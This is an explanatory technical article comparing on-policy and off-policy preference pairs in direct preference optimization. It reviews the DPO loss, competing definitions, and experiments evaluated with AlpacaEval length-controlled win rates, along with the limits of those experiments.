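# On-policy and off-policy preference pairs in direct preference optimization

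## What makes a preference pair on-policy or off-policy?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on examples that each contain a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict human preferences and then train the language model, by trial and error, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert recalls that it took researchers until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked, after which open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made DPO popular. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both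 from 2025, were still trained with it. Lambert thinks DPO gives a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories now have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

Researchers usually call a preference pair on-policy if the model being trained produced both responses, and off-policy if other models or people wrote them. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is its probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Researchers disagree about whether the source of the pairs matters. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) cites some studies that found a clear advantage for on-policy data and others that found little or none.

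### The DPO loss

DPO usually starts from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it on example answers so that it assigns those answers a high probability. They then keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, and measure every later change against it.

The link between preferences and training runs through a hypothetical reward, a number r(x, y) for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. Nobody observes this number. The Bradley-Terry assumption, from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, connects it to the labels that people or machines give:

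P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The chance that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The assumption fails if most labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of rewards can reproduce those choices. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that practitioners often receive a finished preference dataset and cannot check whether the assumption holds in it.

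RLHF looks for the policy that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which is the average, over responses drawn from the trained model, of

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

where π is the trained model and π_ref the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. If the trained model moves to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. It is also asymmetric: with the two models swapped, the same example gives 0.51.

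This penalised problem has an exact solution, and the derivation of DPO rests on it. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divides by a normalising sum Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) runs over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains no separate reward model. DPO trains the policy to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under that formula, and the loss for one pair is

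L = −log σ( β · (log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · (log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)) )

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, and π the model in training. The first bracket is the log of the ratio between the chosen response's probability under π and its probability under the reference model, and the second bracket is the same for the rejected response. The constant β sets how strongly the loss depends on the difference between the two. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment.

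Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −40 and the rejected response −38. Log-probabilities this low are normal, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time).

| State of the model in training | log π, chosen | log π, rejected | Input to σ | Loss |
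|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, identical to the reference | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen up by 5, rejected down by 5 | −35 | −43 | 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1 | 0.31 |
| Chosen down by 5, rejected down by 15 | −45 | −53 | 0.1 × (−5 + 15) = 1 | 0.31 |

As the last row shows, training can reduce the loss while making the chosen response less probable, a known weakness that Lambert notes. This is possible because the loss depends only on the margin between the two changes. The margin also affects the size of each update. Training weights a pair by σ of the negated input, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 in the other two rows, so pairs that the model already orders correctly contribute less.

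Everything in the table comes from four log-probabilities. A language model can assign a log-probability to any text, including text it did not generate and would almost never generate. The same loss can therefore be computed on pairs from any source, and the formula has no term for where a response came from.

### Who wrote the responses, and who labelled them

The terms on-policy and off-policy refer only to which model wrote the responses, not to who labelled them. The labeller can be a person, a reward model, or a general-purpose language model acting as judge. For example, two responses written by the model in training form an on-policy pair even if GPT-4 picks the better one, while two answers from a different chatbot form an off-policy pair even if people compare them carefully.

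The original DPO experiments combined different sources of responses and labels. For summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues used human labels on summaries from a different but similarly trained SFT model. For dialogue, they used an Anthropic dataset with human labels on responses from an unidentified large language model. For film reviews, they generated the text with a model and used a sentiment classifier to choose the winner.

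The distinction matters for any experiment on the source of pairs. If a researcher compares an existing dataset with GPT-4 labels against fresh samples ranked by a small reward model, both the source of the responses and the labeler differ, and either could explain a difference in results. Li and Khashabi avoided this by scoring the responses from both sources with one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B.

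### From fixed datasets to fresh samples

Fixed datasets with responses from many models are at one end of the range. The one that appears most often in this literature is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Its creators took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and drew four models at random for each instruction from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that a given writing style would appear at different levels of quality, and a model trained on the data could not simply equate the two. GPT-4 scored the 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with all four responses to an instruction in a single prompt to keep its standard consistent.

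A response in UltraFeedback is on-policy only for the model that wrote it. An answer by LLaMA2-7B-Chat, for example, is off-policy for every other model. Researchers use the dataset to train newer models, so they can treat all of it as off-policy.

In one-shot sampling, the developer draws responses from the SFT model once, labels them, and trains on the result. Rafailov and colleagues outlined DPO this way: the developer samples two responses per prompt from the reference model, collects preferences, then optimises. They added that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets. For cases where the model behind a dataset is unavailable, they proposed first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses. Off-policy DPO thus became common practice because it was convenient. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on AI agents that carry out research tasks, used one-shot sampling. Its SFT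 model attempted each task several times, and the developers paired the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest-scoring ones, giving up to four pairs per task. About 21,000 pairs remained after they dropped those with tied scores.

In iterative DPO, the developer trains in rounds and draws new responses from the latest model between them. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), for example, the current policy writes two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt in every round, the reward model PairRM picks the winner, and the checkpoint from the start of the round becomes the new reference model. When the reference model is updated along with the samples, a later round differs from one-shot DPO both in how fresh the data is and in the model against which the loss measures change.

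Online DPO goes furthest toward on-policy data. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes it as drawing new pairs from the current policy at every training step and scoring them with a reward model. Generating text during training gives up one of the attractions of the original DPO, which didn't need to.

### Three meanings of "on-policy"

Researchers define "on-policy" differently. Li and Khashabi count a response as on-policy if it comes from the SFT model or from the model in training, and they note in a footnote that reinforcement learning researchers traditionally reserve the word for samples from the current policy. Under the traditional usage, a sample from the SFT model becomes off-policy once training has changed the model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) follows that usage, with "off-policy" for responses that the model generated before training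 and "offline" for responses from the dataset. The same responses can therefore be on-policy in one paper and off-policy in another. Pan and colleagues use a definition between these two, which includes samples from the policy in training or from a recent checkpoint but doesn't specify how recent.

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for models that read both images and text, defines a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small constant ε. Who wrote the response doesn't matter, so a sentence by a human writer qualifies if the reference model could plausibly have produced it.

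| Source of the responses | Li and Khashabi | Reinforcement learning usage | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models or people | Off-policy | Off-policy | On-policy if probable enough under the reference model |
| SFT model, sampled once | On-policy | Off-policy after the first update | Usually on-policy |
| Latest model, sampled each round | On-policy | Off-policy after the round's first update | Usually on-policy |
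| Current model, sampled at every step | On-policy | On-policy | Usually on-policy |

Unlike authorship, the probability-based definition accounts for outside responses that are close to what the model would write. It is hard to apply literally because long answers have very low probabilities even when the model wrote them. A 300-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.7, for example, has an overall probability below 10⁻⁴⁶. Any fixed ε would exclude long answers or admit almost all short ones, so a usable version would need some correction for length.

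The text below uses the definition closest to Li and Khashabi's. An on-policy pair has two responses from the model being trained, at its starting checkpoint or later. An off-policy pair has responses written by other models or people. Most experiments that compare sources within DPO draw their on-policy samples from the SFT model, which fits this definition. The terms one-shot, iterative and online specify how fresh the samples are. Reinforcement learning researchers care about this freshness, so a disappointing result for on-policy DPO is often a result for samples they would call off-policy.

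Some pairs fit neither class. A pair with one response from the model and one from outside is mixed. The pairs in *P²-DPO* are also borderline, because the model generates both responses but does not sample them from its distribution for the training prompt. It writes the preferred response when given an extra close-up of the relevant part of the image and the rejected response when that part is erased, then trains on both as answers to the original image.

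### How experiments score the trained model

Most of these comparisons rely on the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers, reading each pair in random order and giving the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

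Long answers could easily inflate the raw win rate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 50.0% to 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise, its score fell to 22.9%. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the same three prompts gave scores between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for this gain is weaker (p = 0.07) than the evidence that the score became less sensitive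 to length.

The score has several weaknesses that matter when differences between training methods are small. With 805 instructions, a score near 25% has a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so a gap of a point or two between two models means little without repetition. The correction adjusts only for length. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists two other biases of AI judges, which favor answers in a certain position and their own writing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that four of five AI judges chose the version with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did. That test used only 30 pairs, and the exception was GPT-4o, a relative of AlpacaEval's judge, so the size of this bias on AlpacaEval is uncertain. The score can also be deliberately manipulated. *Cheating Automatic LLM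 Benchmarks* (2024) obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a fixed reply unrelated to the instructions.

Bias can also enter earlier, when the pairs are labelled. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), reward models favour longer responses, as AI judges do. Training may then teach a model the same habits that the benchmark over-rewards. Using the same labeller for on-policy and off-policy pairs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because responses from one source may have more of the favoured trait for the labeller to select.

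Off-policy pairs can also bias the evaluation. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 wrote some of the responses and did all the labelling, and a closely related model judges AlpacaEval. A model that learns GPT-4's style from those pairs could therefore win comparisons for reasons other than quality. It is somewhat reassuring that Dubois and colleagues got the same order when they ranked five models with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges. But the scores changed considerably. Mistral Large scored 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 45.5% with itself as judge. A shift of about 13 points did not reorder five quite different models, but it could reorder two copies of the same model that differ only in their preference pairs, since these are often just a few points apart.

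## Do pairs from the model itself give better results?

On-policy and off-policy pairs gave nearly the same overall results in the comparison that best isolates the source of the pairs. Experiments that found a large advantage for on-policy pairs usually also changed something else, such as the labeller or the quality of the responses. On-policy pairs may still be better for mathematics and code, although the evidence comes from few test questions.

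### Changing only the source

Earlier studies often compared DPO on a fixed dataset with reinforcement learning on fresh samples, which changes both the algorithm and the data. Li and Khashabi kept the DPO loss and changed only the pairs. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters each, Meta's finished chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI's (Ai2) Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT. The second is a version of Llama that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, so it is a more typical starting point for DPO.

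The off-policy pairs came from two datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback supplied about 60,000 prompts, each with two responses from its pool of models. HelpSteer2 takes its prompts mostly from conversations that chatbot users shared online, and its responses from Nvidia's Nemotron models, Mixtral-8x7B and human writers. For the on-policy pairs, Li and Khashabi sampled several responses to each prompt from the starting model. One reward model scored the responses from both sources. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Every run made a single pass over the same number of pairs.

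| Starting model | Dataset | Win rate before DPO | After off-policy DPO | After on-policy DPO | On-policy minus off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback | 8.52% | 14.23% | 15.17% | +0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.36% | 27.87% | 27.28% | −0.59 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | HelpSteer2 | 8.52% | 14.74% | 15.26% | +0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.36% | 24.81% | 25.09% | +0.28 |

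The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. On-policy pairs scored higher in three of the four comparisons, with an average lead of 0.29 points over all four. Every gap is smaller than the standard error of either score being compared. Li and Khashabi call the gap minimal.

On the average of eight benchmarks that need no AI judge, on-policy and off-policy pairs never differed by more than 0.42 points, and off-policy pairs were ahead once. Seven of the benchmarks test knowledge and common sense, and the eighth, IFEval, checks whether an answer obeys precise instructions. Differences on individual benchmarks were larger, but neither source was consistently ahead. With HelpSteer2, for example, on-policy pairs scored 2.95 points higher than off-policy pairs on IFEval for Tulu but 3.14 points lower for Llama. On-policy pairs didn't prevent a loss of knowledge either. Training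 on UltraFeedback prompts lowered Tulu's score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, from 63.67 to 58.77 with off-policy pairs and to 58.70 with on-policy pairs.

Other choices had larger effects than the source of the responses. Llama gained about three points from training on UltraFeedback and less than one from HelpSteer2, whichever source supplied the responses. Llama wrote all the responses in its on-policy runs, so the 2.2-point difference between those two runs must come from the prompts or their number. Tulu gained between 5.7 and 6.7 points in all four of its runs.

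The sampling method also mattered. In a separate test with Llama, Li and Khashabi drew four responses per prompt and tried two ways of making them more varied. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more frequent, from their usual 0.7 to 1, 2 and 3, and the win rate fell slightly each time, to 26.94%, 26.77% and 26.18%. When they asked the model to write responses that differed from its earlier ones, the win rate dropped to 21.41%, below its level before DPO. The reward model rated these more varied responses lower. Win rates from a model's own pairs can therefore differ by six points, about ten times the gap between on-policy and off-policy pairs for the same model and dataset.

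One weakness of the comparison is that every run used the same training settings, with β = 0.1 and one learning rate. Li and Khashabi chose these settings after a search, but they warn that a better configuration could have changed the result. If on-policy and off-policy pairs work best with different values of β, using the same value for both would put one at a disadvantage.

### Tasks with a right answer

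Similar overall scores can hide opposite effects on different tasks. Li and Khashabi expected on-policy pairs to help with questions that have a right answer and to make little difference elsewhere. In earlier comparisons of online and offline training, the gains had been largest on grade-school mathematics and smallest on general chat. To test this expectation, they had GPT-4o mini sort the AlpacaEval instructions into 16 categories and examined four of them.

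For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training with on-policy pairs gave scores 5.72 points higher than off-policy pairs in math and 7.02 points higher in coding, but 2.85 points lower in creative writing and 3.29 points lower in personal recommendations. The overall score was slightly lower with on-policy pairs, so losses in other categories must have roughly cancelled the gains in math and coding. Li and Khashabi conclude that developers should sample from their own model where answers are easy to check, and can otherwise save money by using existing data.

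The evidence for this advice is suggestive at best. The 805 instructions are split among sixteen categories, an average of about 50 each. With 50 instructions, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of up to 6.5 points. Both models answered the same instructions, which cancels some of the error, but a three-point gap is still well within the noise, and a seven-point gap may be too. The scores also come from GPT-4 Turbo's preferences between answers, so although Li and Khashabi describe math and coding as verifiable, a win on AlpacaEval doesn't establish that an answer was correct or that a program ran.

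*3D-Properties* (2024) tests this more directly on MATH, a dataset of competition problems with worked solutions. It compares all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses in the chosen and rejected positions. DPO performed best when both responses came from the model being trained. This agrees with the math result from AlpacaEval.

But the off-policy pairs in that experiment were unusual. The chosen response was the dataset's own solution, and the rejected response came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model. Such responses differ in layout, length and vocabulary as well as in correctness, and a model can reduce the DPO loss by learning any of these differences. When one model writes both responses, correctness is more likely to be the main difference between them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this kind of pair than against off-policy pairs in general.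 A fairer test would use right and wrong solutions from another model of similar ability.

Developers of agents, which use tools over many steps to complete a task, have made opposite choices. The *OffSeeker* project trained on its SFT model's own attempts. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) presents a method that learns only from recordings of an expert policy and neither runs the environment nor calls an outside model during training. Comparing the two projects doesn't show which source is better, because their tasks, models and training methods differ. *Agentic-DPO* also points out that an agent's decision can be written in several valid ways, so an expert's action and the model's own can differ in wording even when they do exactly the same thing. This complicates any future comparison of the two sources.

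### Earlier experiments with larger gains

The case for self-generated pairs looked much stronger in 2024. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared online DPO with offline DPO, which trains on existing preference datasets. They trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 they used, on three tasks, and human raters compared the models' outputs.

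| Task | Raters preferred online DPO | Tie | Raters preferred offline DPO | Mean quality, online | Mean quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The quality scores run from 1 to 5. Guo and colleagues also tracked the summarisation models during training, using Google's Gemini Pro as judge. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising and took the lead after 4,000. They attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the model had learned the fixed pairs too closely. For the human comparison they picked the best model from each method, so offline DPO's results in the table don't simply reflect training for too long.

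However, the two methods had different labellers. People had labelled the fixed datasets, whereas PaLM 2-L, a much larger model than the one in training, labelled the fresh samples. Guo and colleagues then repeated the summarisation experiment with smaller labellers. With Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82.12% of comparisons when PaLM 2-L labelled the pairs, 46.71% with the smaller PaLM 2-S, and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS, the smallest. The model in training wrote both responses in all three cases. Human raters judged the two methods closer when PaLM 2-XS was the labeller, but they also found no advantage for online DPO, which had a mean quality of 3.41 against 3.46 for offline DPO.

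These results make it hard to attribute the large gains in the table to the source of the responses, though the evidence doesn't rule out a benefit. In another test, Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S on helpful dialogue with the smaller, weaker PaLM 2-XS as labeller, and online DPO still won 59.44% of comparisons with offline DPO. An offline run in which PaLM 2-L relabels the fixed pairs would be needed to separate the effect of the source from that of the labeller.

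*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a comparison that Ai2 ran while developing its Tulu 3 family of open models. The researchers made three preference datasets from one set of prompts and had GPT-4o rate the responses in all three on the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback. In the first dataset, all responses came from outside models. In the second, which they called strictly on-policy, every pair had one response from the 8B SFT model and one from an outside model. The third combined the first two so that each model contributed the same number of responses. Including responses from the SFT model raised the average score across a broad set of benchmarks compared with the first, fully off-policy dataset.

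Despite its name, the strictly on-policy dataset contained only mixed pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how well pairs of two self-generated responses would do. It does suggest that a model benefits from training on pairs that include one of its own responses. The outside pool contained larger and stronger models, so the SFT model's response was probably the rejected one in most pairs, and training would then have pushed the model away from its own mistakes and toward better answers. *3D-Properties* tests a related arrangement, which it describes as common in industry, where the chosen response is always off-policy and the rejected response is always on-policy. This arrangement did worse than pairs with two on-policy responses.

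In Ai2's final recipe for the 8B model, only 19,444 of the 271,409 preference pairs, or about 7%, were on-policy. The researchers chose the mix for its average performance and for specific skills, and many of the other pairs came from prompts selected to improve precise instruction-following or general chat.

### What else changes with the source

A developer can sample a model as many times as the budget allows and keep only the best and worst responses, whereas a fixed dataset often has just two responses per prompt. Choosing from more samples widens the quality gap within a pair and improves the chosen response. The table shows the size of this effect, assuming for simplicity that reward scores for one prompt are normally distributed.

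| Responses sampled | Expected gap between best and worst, in standard deviations | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 1.42 |
| 64 | 4.69 | 2.34 |

Li and Khashabi don't say how many responses they sampled per prompt in their main runs. If it was four, as in their diversity test, the on-policy pairs had nearly twice the reward gap that two random samples would have. This could have made the on-policy results look better. But UltraFeedback's pool mixes strong and weak models, and two of its responses may differ more in quality than the best and worst of four from one model. The average reward gap in each set of pairs would show which effect was larger.

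*3D-Properties* built its on-policy pairs from eight candidates per problem. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) generated 64 responses per prompt. They chose the highest-scoring response and rejected the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, because earlier work on English had found that a moderately bad response is more useful for training than the worst one. They applied the same pipeline to another model's responses for their off-policy comparison, so selection can't explain the difference between the two sources in their experiment.

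Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the gains from their method require on-policy data. On EuroEval, a set of language tests that do not depend on an AI judge, the off-policy version gained at most 1.7 points. The largest on-policy gain for EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, was 3.6 points, in Italian. But when they trained a separate version for each language, the other six languages gained one point or less, and two of them scored lower than before, so a typical on-policy gain was no larger than the best off-policy one. The model that wrote the off-policy responses was also much smaller, with 3 billion parameters. Its responses may have been less useful because they were worse, in which case the experiment is weak evidence that their source mattered.

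*InCo-DPO* (2025) compares training on a model's own responses with training on responses from a much stronger model. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from each source. For Mistral-Base, which had no instruction tuning, pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave a significantly higher length-controlled win rate than its own pairs. The researchers suspect this was because Qwen's responses had much higher reward scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already instruction-tuned, did better with their own responses. So either source can give better results, depending on how good the outside responses are and how capable the model being trained already is.

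Li and Khashabi found that quality also matters within off-policy data. They trained Llama on 10% to 50% of UltraFeedback and compared four ways of choosing which pairs to keep. Keeping the pairs with the highest total reward worked better than keeping those the starting model rated most probable, except when they kept half the dataset. It also worked better than keeping the pairs with the largest reward gap or the least similar responses. Selection by probability should have done best if resemblance to the model's own output were what mattered most in a pair. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott report that Pan and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen response dominates the final result.

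Off-policy datasets also differ greatly from one another. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five widely used preference datasets and shows that the same 8B model reaches different average scores depending on which one it trains on. Ai2 kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref but replaced the responses and labels, using its own pipeline and a newer pool of models. The new versions gave better results than the originals. UltraFeedback's responses date from 2023, so on-policy pairs that beat it are only weak evidence that on-policy pairs would beat off-policy pairs from current models.

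Both responses in an on-policy pair come from the same model, but those in an UltraFeedback pair usually come from different ones. *DCRM* (2025) classifies preference datasets by whether the two responses share a source. When they don't, developers sometimes label the pair by the models' reputations, always marking the stronger model's response as preferred. A model trained on such pairs can learn to recognise a writer's style without learning what makes a response good. UltraFeedback and self-generated pairs therefore differ both in which models wrote the responses and in whether one model wrote both, so comparing them doesn't isolate either effect. The Qwen pairs in *InCo-DPO* avoid this problem because one outside model wrote both responses. They gave better results than on-policy pairs for Mistral-Base and worse results for the instruction-tuned models.

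When a reward model prefers longer responses, picking the best of several samples can strengthen the effect of that preference. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), which proposes a version of DPO that gives more weight to the beginning of a response, reports better results with on-policy than with off-policy data for every method tested. It also notes that models trained on the on-policy data were more verbose, because the reward model had preferred longer responses when selecting the pairs. Some of the measured advantage could therefore come from extra length, at least in win rates without a length correction.

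Response length probably doesn't explain all of the gains in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. Their online models wrote much longer responses, so the researchers sorted the summaries into six groups by length. Human raters scored online DPO higher than the alternatives at a given length. But length clearly affected the ratings. On helpful dialogue, telling the labeller to prefer very short responses cut the average response from about 120 tokens to 40 and lowered the mean human rating from 4.08 to 3.26. That drop is larger than the 0.64-point gap between online and offline DPO on the same task.

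Li and Khashabi also checked whether on-policy pairs simply help more with longer answers, which math and coding questions often need. When they grouped AlpacaEval results by length, the on-policy advantage did not grow as answers got longer. Length is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference between tasks, although the error bars around the groups are wide enough that a small effect is possible.

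If the judge resembles the labeller, a model may win by learning the judge's preferences. Li and Khashabi reduced this risk by labelling with a reward model built on Google's Gemma and evaluating with GPT-4 Turbo, though the GPT-4 responses in UltraFeedback may still have helped the off-policy pairs slightly. Guo and colleagues used two Google models, PaLM 2-L to label and Gemini Pro to judge, but human raters confirmed the main result.

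Zhang, Basirat and Elliott used a reward model and a main judge that both came from Alibaba's Qwen family, so they repeated the evaluation with Magistral, a model from Mistral. With the Qwen judge, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on its own responses beat its original version in all seven languages, with win rates of 55.5% to 66.3%. With Magistral, the win rates were 47.4% to 54.9%, and the trained model lost in English and Danish. The drop could be due to similar preferences in the Qwen reward model and judge, or to Magistral's lower accuracy. On a multilingual test, Magistral picked the better response in 78.9% of cases, against 90.8% for the Qwen judge, and a less accurate judge tends to push win rates toward 50%. Either way, changing the judge moved the English result by about eight points, far more than any gap between sources in the four overall comparisons by Li and Khashabi.

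## Why do some models gain more from other models' responses?

Weaker models tend to gain more from other models' responses, while stronger models gain more from their own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* provides the most direct evidence and attributes the pattern to two stages of training that need different data. A simpler explanation, which fits most of the same results, is that a model learns more from whichever source contains the better responses. Neither explanation fits all the results, and the difference in quality between the two responses in each pair may account for part of the rest.

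### Two rounds of training in every order

The researchers ran two rounds of DPO on three models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RLHF at Meta. For Zephyr-7B, they used the SFT version, which is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the conversation dataset UltraChat. The third model was Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, which they first gave the same kind of fine-tuning. In each round, a model trained on either UltraFeedback pairs or pairs of its own responses, so there were four possible sequences.

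The off-policy pairs combined UltraFeedback's highest-rated response to a prompt with one of the other three, chosen at random. The on-policy pairs were sampled from the latest checkpoint for the same prompts. PairRM labelled both kinds of pair, so a difference in labeller can't explain the results. The table gives the length-controlled win rate before each round and the change after it, in points.

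| Model | Earlier training | Win rate before the round | Change with off-policy pairs | Change with on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No DPO | 24.59% | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Off-policy round | 27.73% | +0.10 | +12.84 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | On-policy round | 34.04% | +2.32 | +10.48 |
| Zephyr-7B | No DPO | 8.12% | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Zephyr-7B | Off-policy round | 20.77% | +3.00 | +12.51 |
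| Zephyr-7B | On-policy round | 13.70% | +8.52 | +5.46 |
| Phi-2 | No DPO | 5.81% | +0.16 | −1.60 |
| Phi-2 | Off-policy round | 5.97% | +0.47 | −1.05 |
| Phi-2 | On-policy round | 4.21% | +1.52 | +1.34 |

Llama always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr at first gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback, but after one off-policy round its own responses became four times as useful. Starting with off-policy pairs helped Zephyr a great deal. It finished at 33.28% with off-policy pairs followed by on-policy pairs, compared with 19.16% after two on-policy rounds. Phi-2 barely improved with either source, and the differences could be noise because a score near 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

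The second off-policy round apparently reused the UltraFeedback pairs from the first, whereas the on-policy pairs were new each time. This reuse probably explains some of the fall in Zephyr's off-policy gain from 12.65 to 3.00 points, because Zephyr still gained 8.52 points from UltraFeedback in the second round when it had not already trained on those pairs. It doesn't explain why the gain from Zephyr's own responses rose from 5.58 to 12.51 points.

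The Llama result conflicts with the near-tie that Li and Khashabi found for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative with almost the same starting score. Off-policy UltraFeedback pairs helped by a similar amount in both experiments, 3.14 and 3.51 points, but on-policy pairs added 9.45 points in the first experiment and 2.92 in Li and Khashabi's. The first experiment used β = 0.01, a tenth of Li and Khashabi's value, and a lower β lets the model move further from the reference model. The labellers also differed. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

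### Diverse responses first, better responses later

The researchers explain the pattern with an "alignment stage assumption". In the "preference injection" stage, a model rarely writes a response that the labeller would rate highly, so comparing two of its own responses teaches it little about good ones. Pairs from many other models cover a wider range and teach it more. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the model can already write good responses and benefits most from high-quality pairs. On this account, Llama was in the fine-tuning stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the injection stage, and Zephyr moved from injection to fine-tuning during its off-policy round.

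To separate these properties from who wrote the responses, the researchers trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but they come from a single model, as Zephyr's own pairs do.

| Source of the pairs | Zephyr's gain with no earlier DPO | Zephyr's gain after one off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +12.65 | +3.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +5.41 | +8.55 |
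| Zephyr itself | +5.58 | +12.51 |

Llama's responses were better than UltraFeedback's. GPT-4 Turbo compared a random Llama response with UltraFeedback's chosen response on 805 prompts, and Llama's had a length-controlled win rate of 58.84%. Yet in the first round, training on Llama's responses improved Zephyr less than half as much as training on UltraFeedback's did, and about as much as training on Zephyr's own. This is the best evidence that response quality alone doesn't determine which source works better.

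After an off-policy round, Llama's pairs overtook UltraFeedback's, as the two-stage account predicts. Zephyr's own pairs beat Llama's by about four points, but this advantage comes entirely from the length correction. The raw win rates were almost equal, at 37.03% with Llama's pairs and 36.85% with Zephyr's own.

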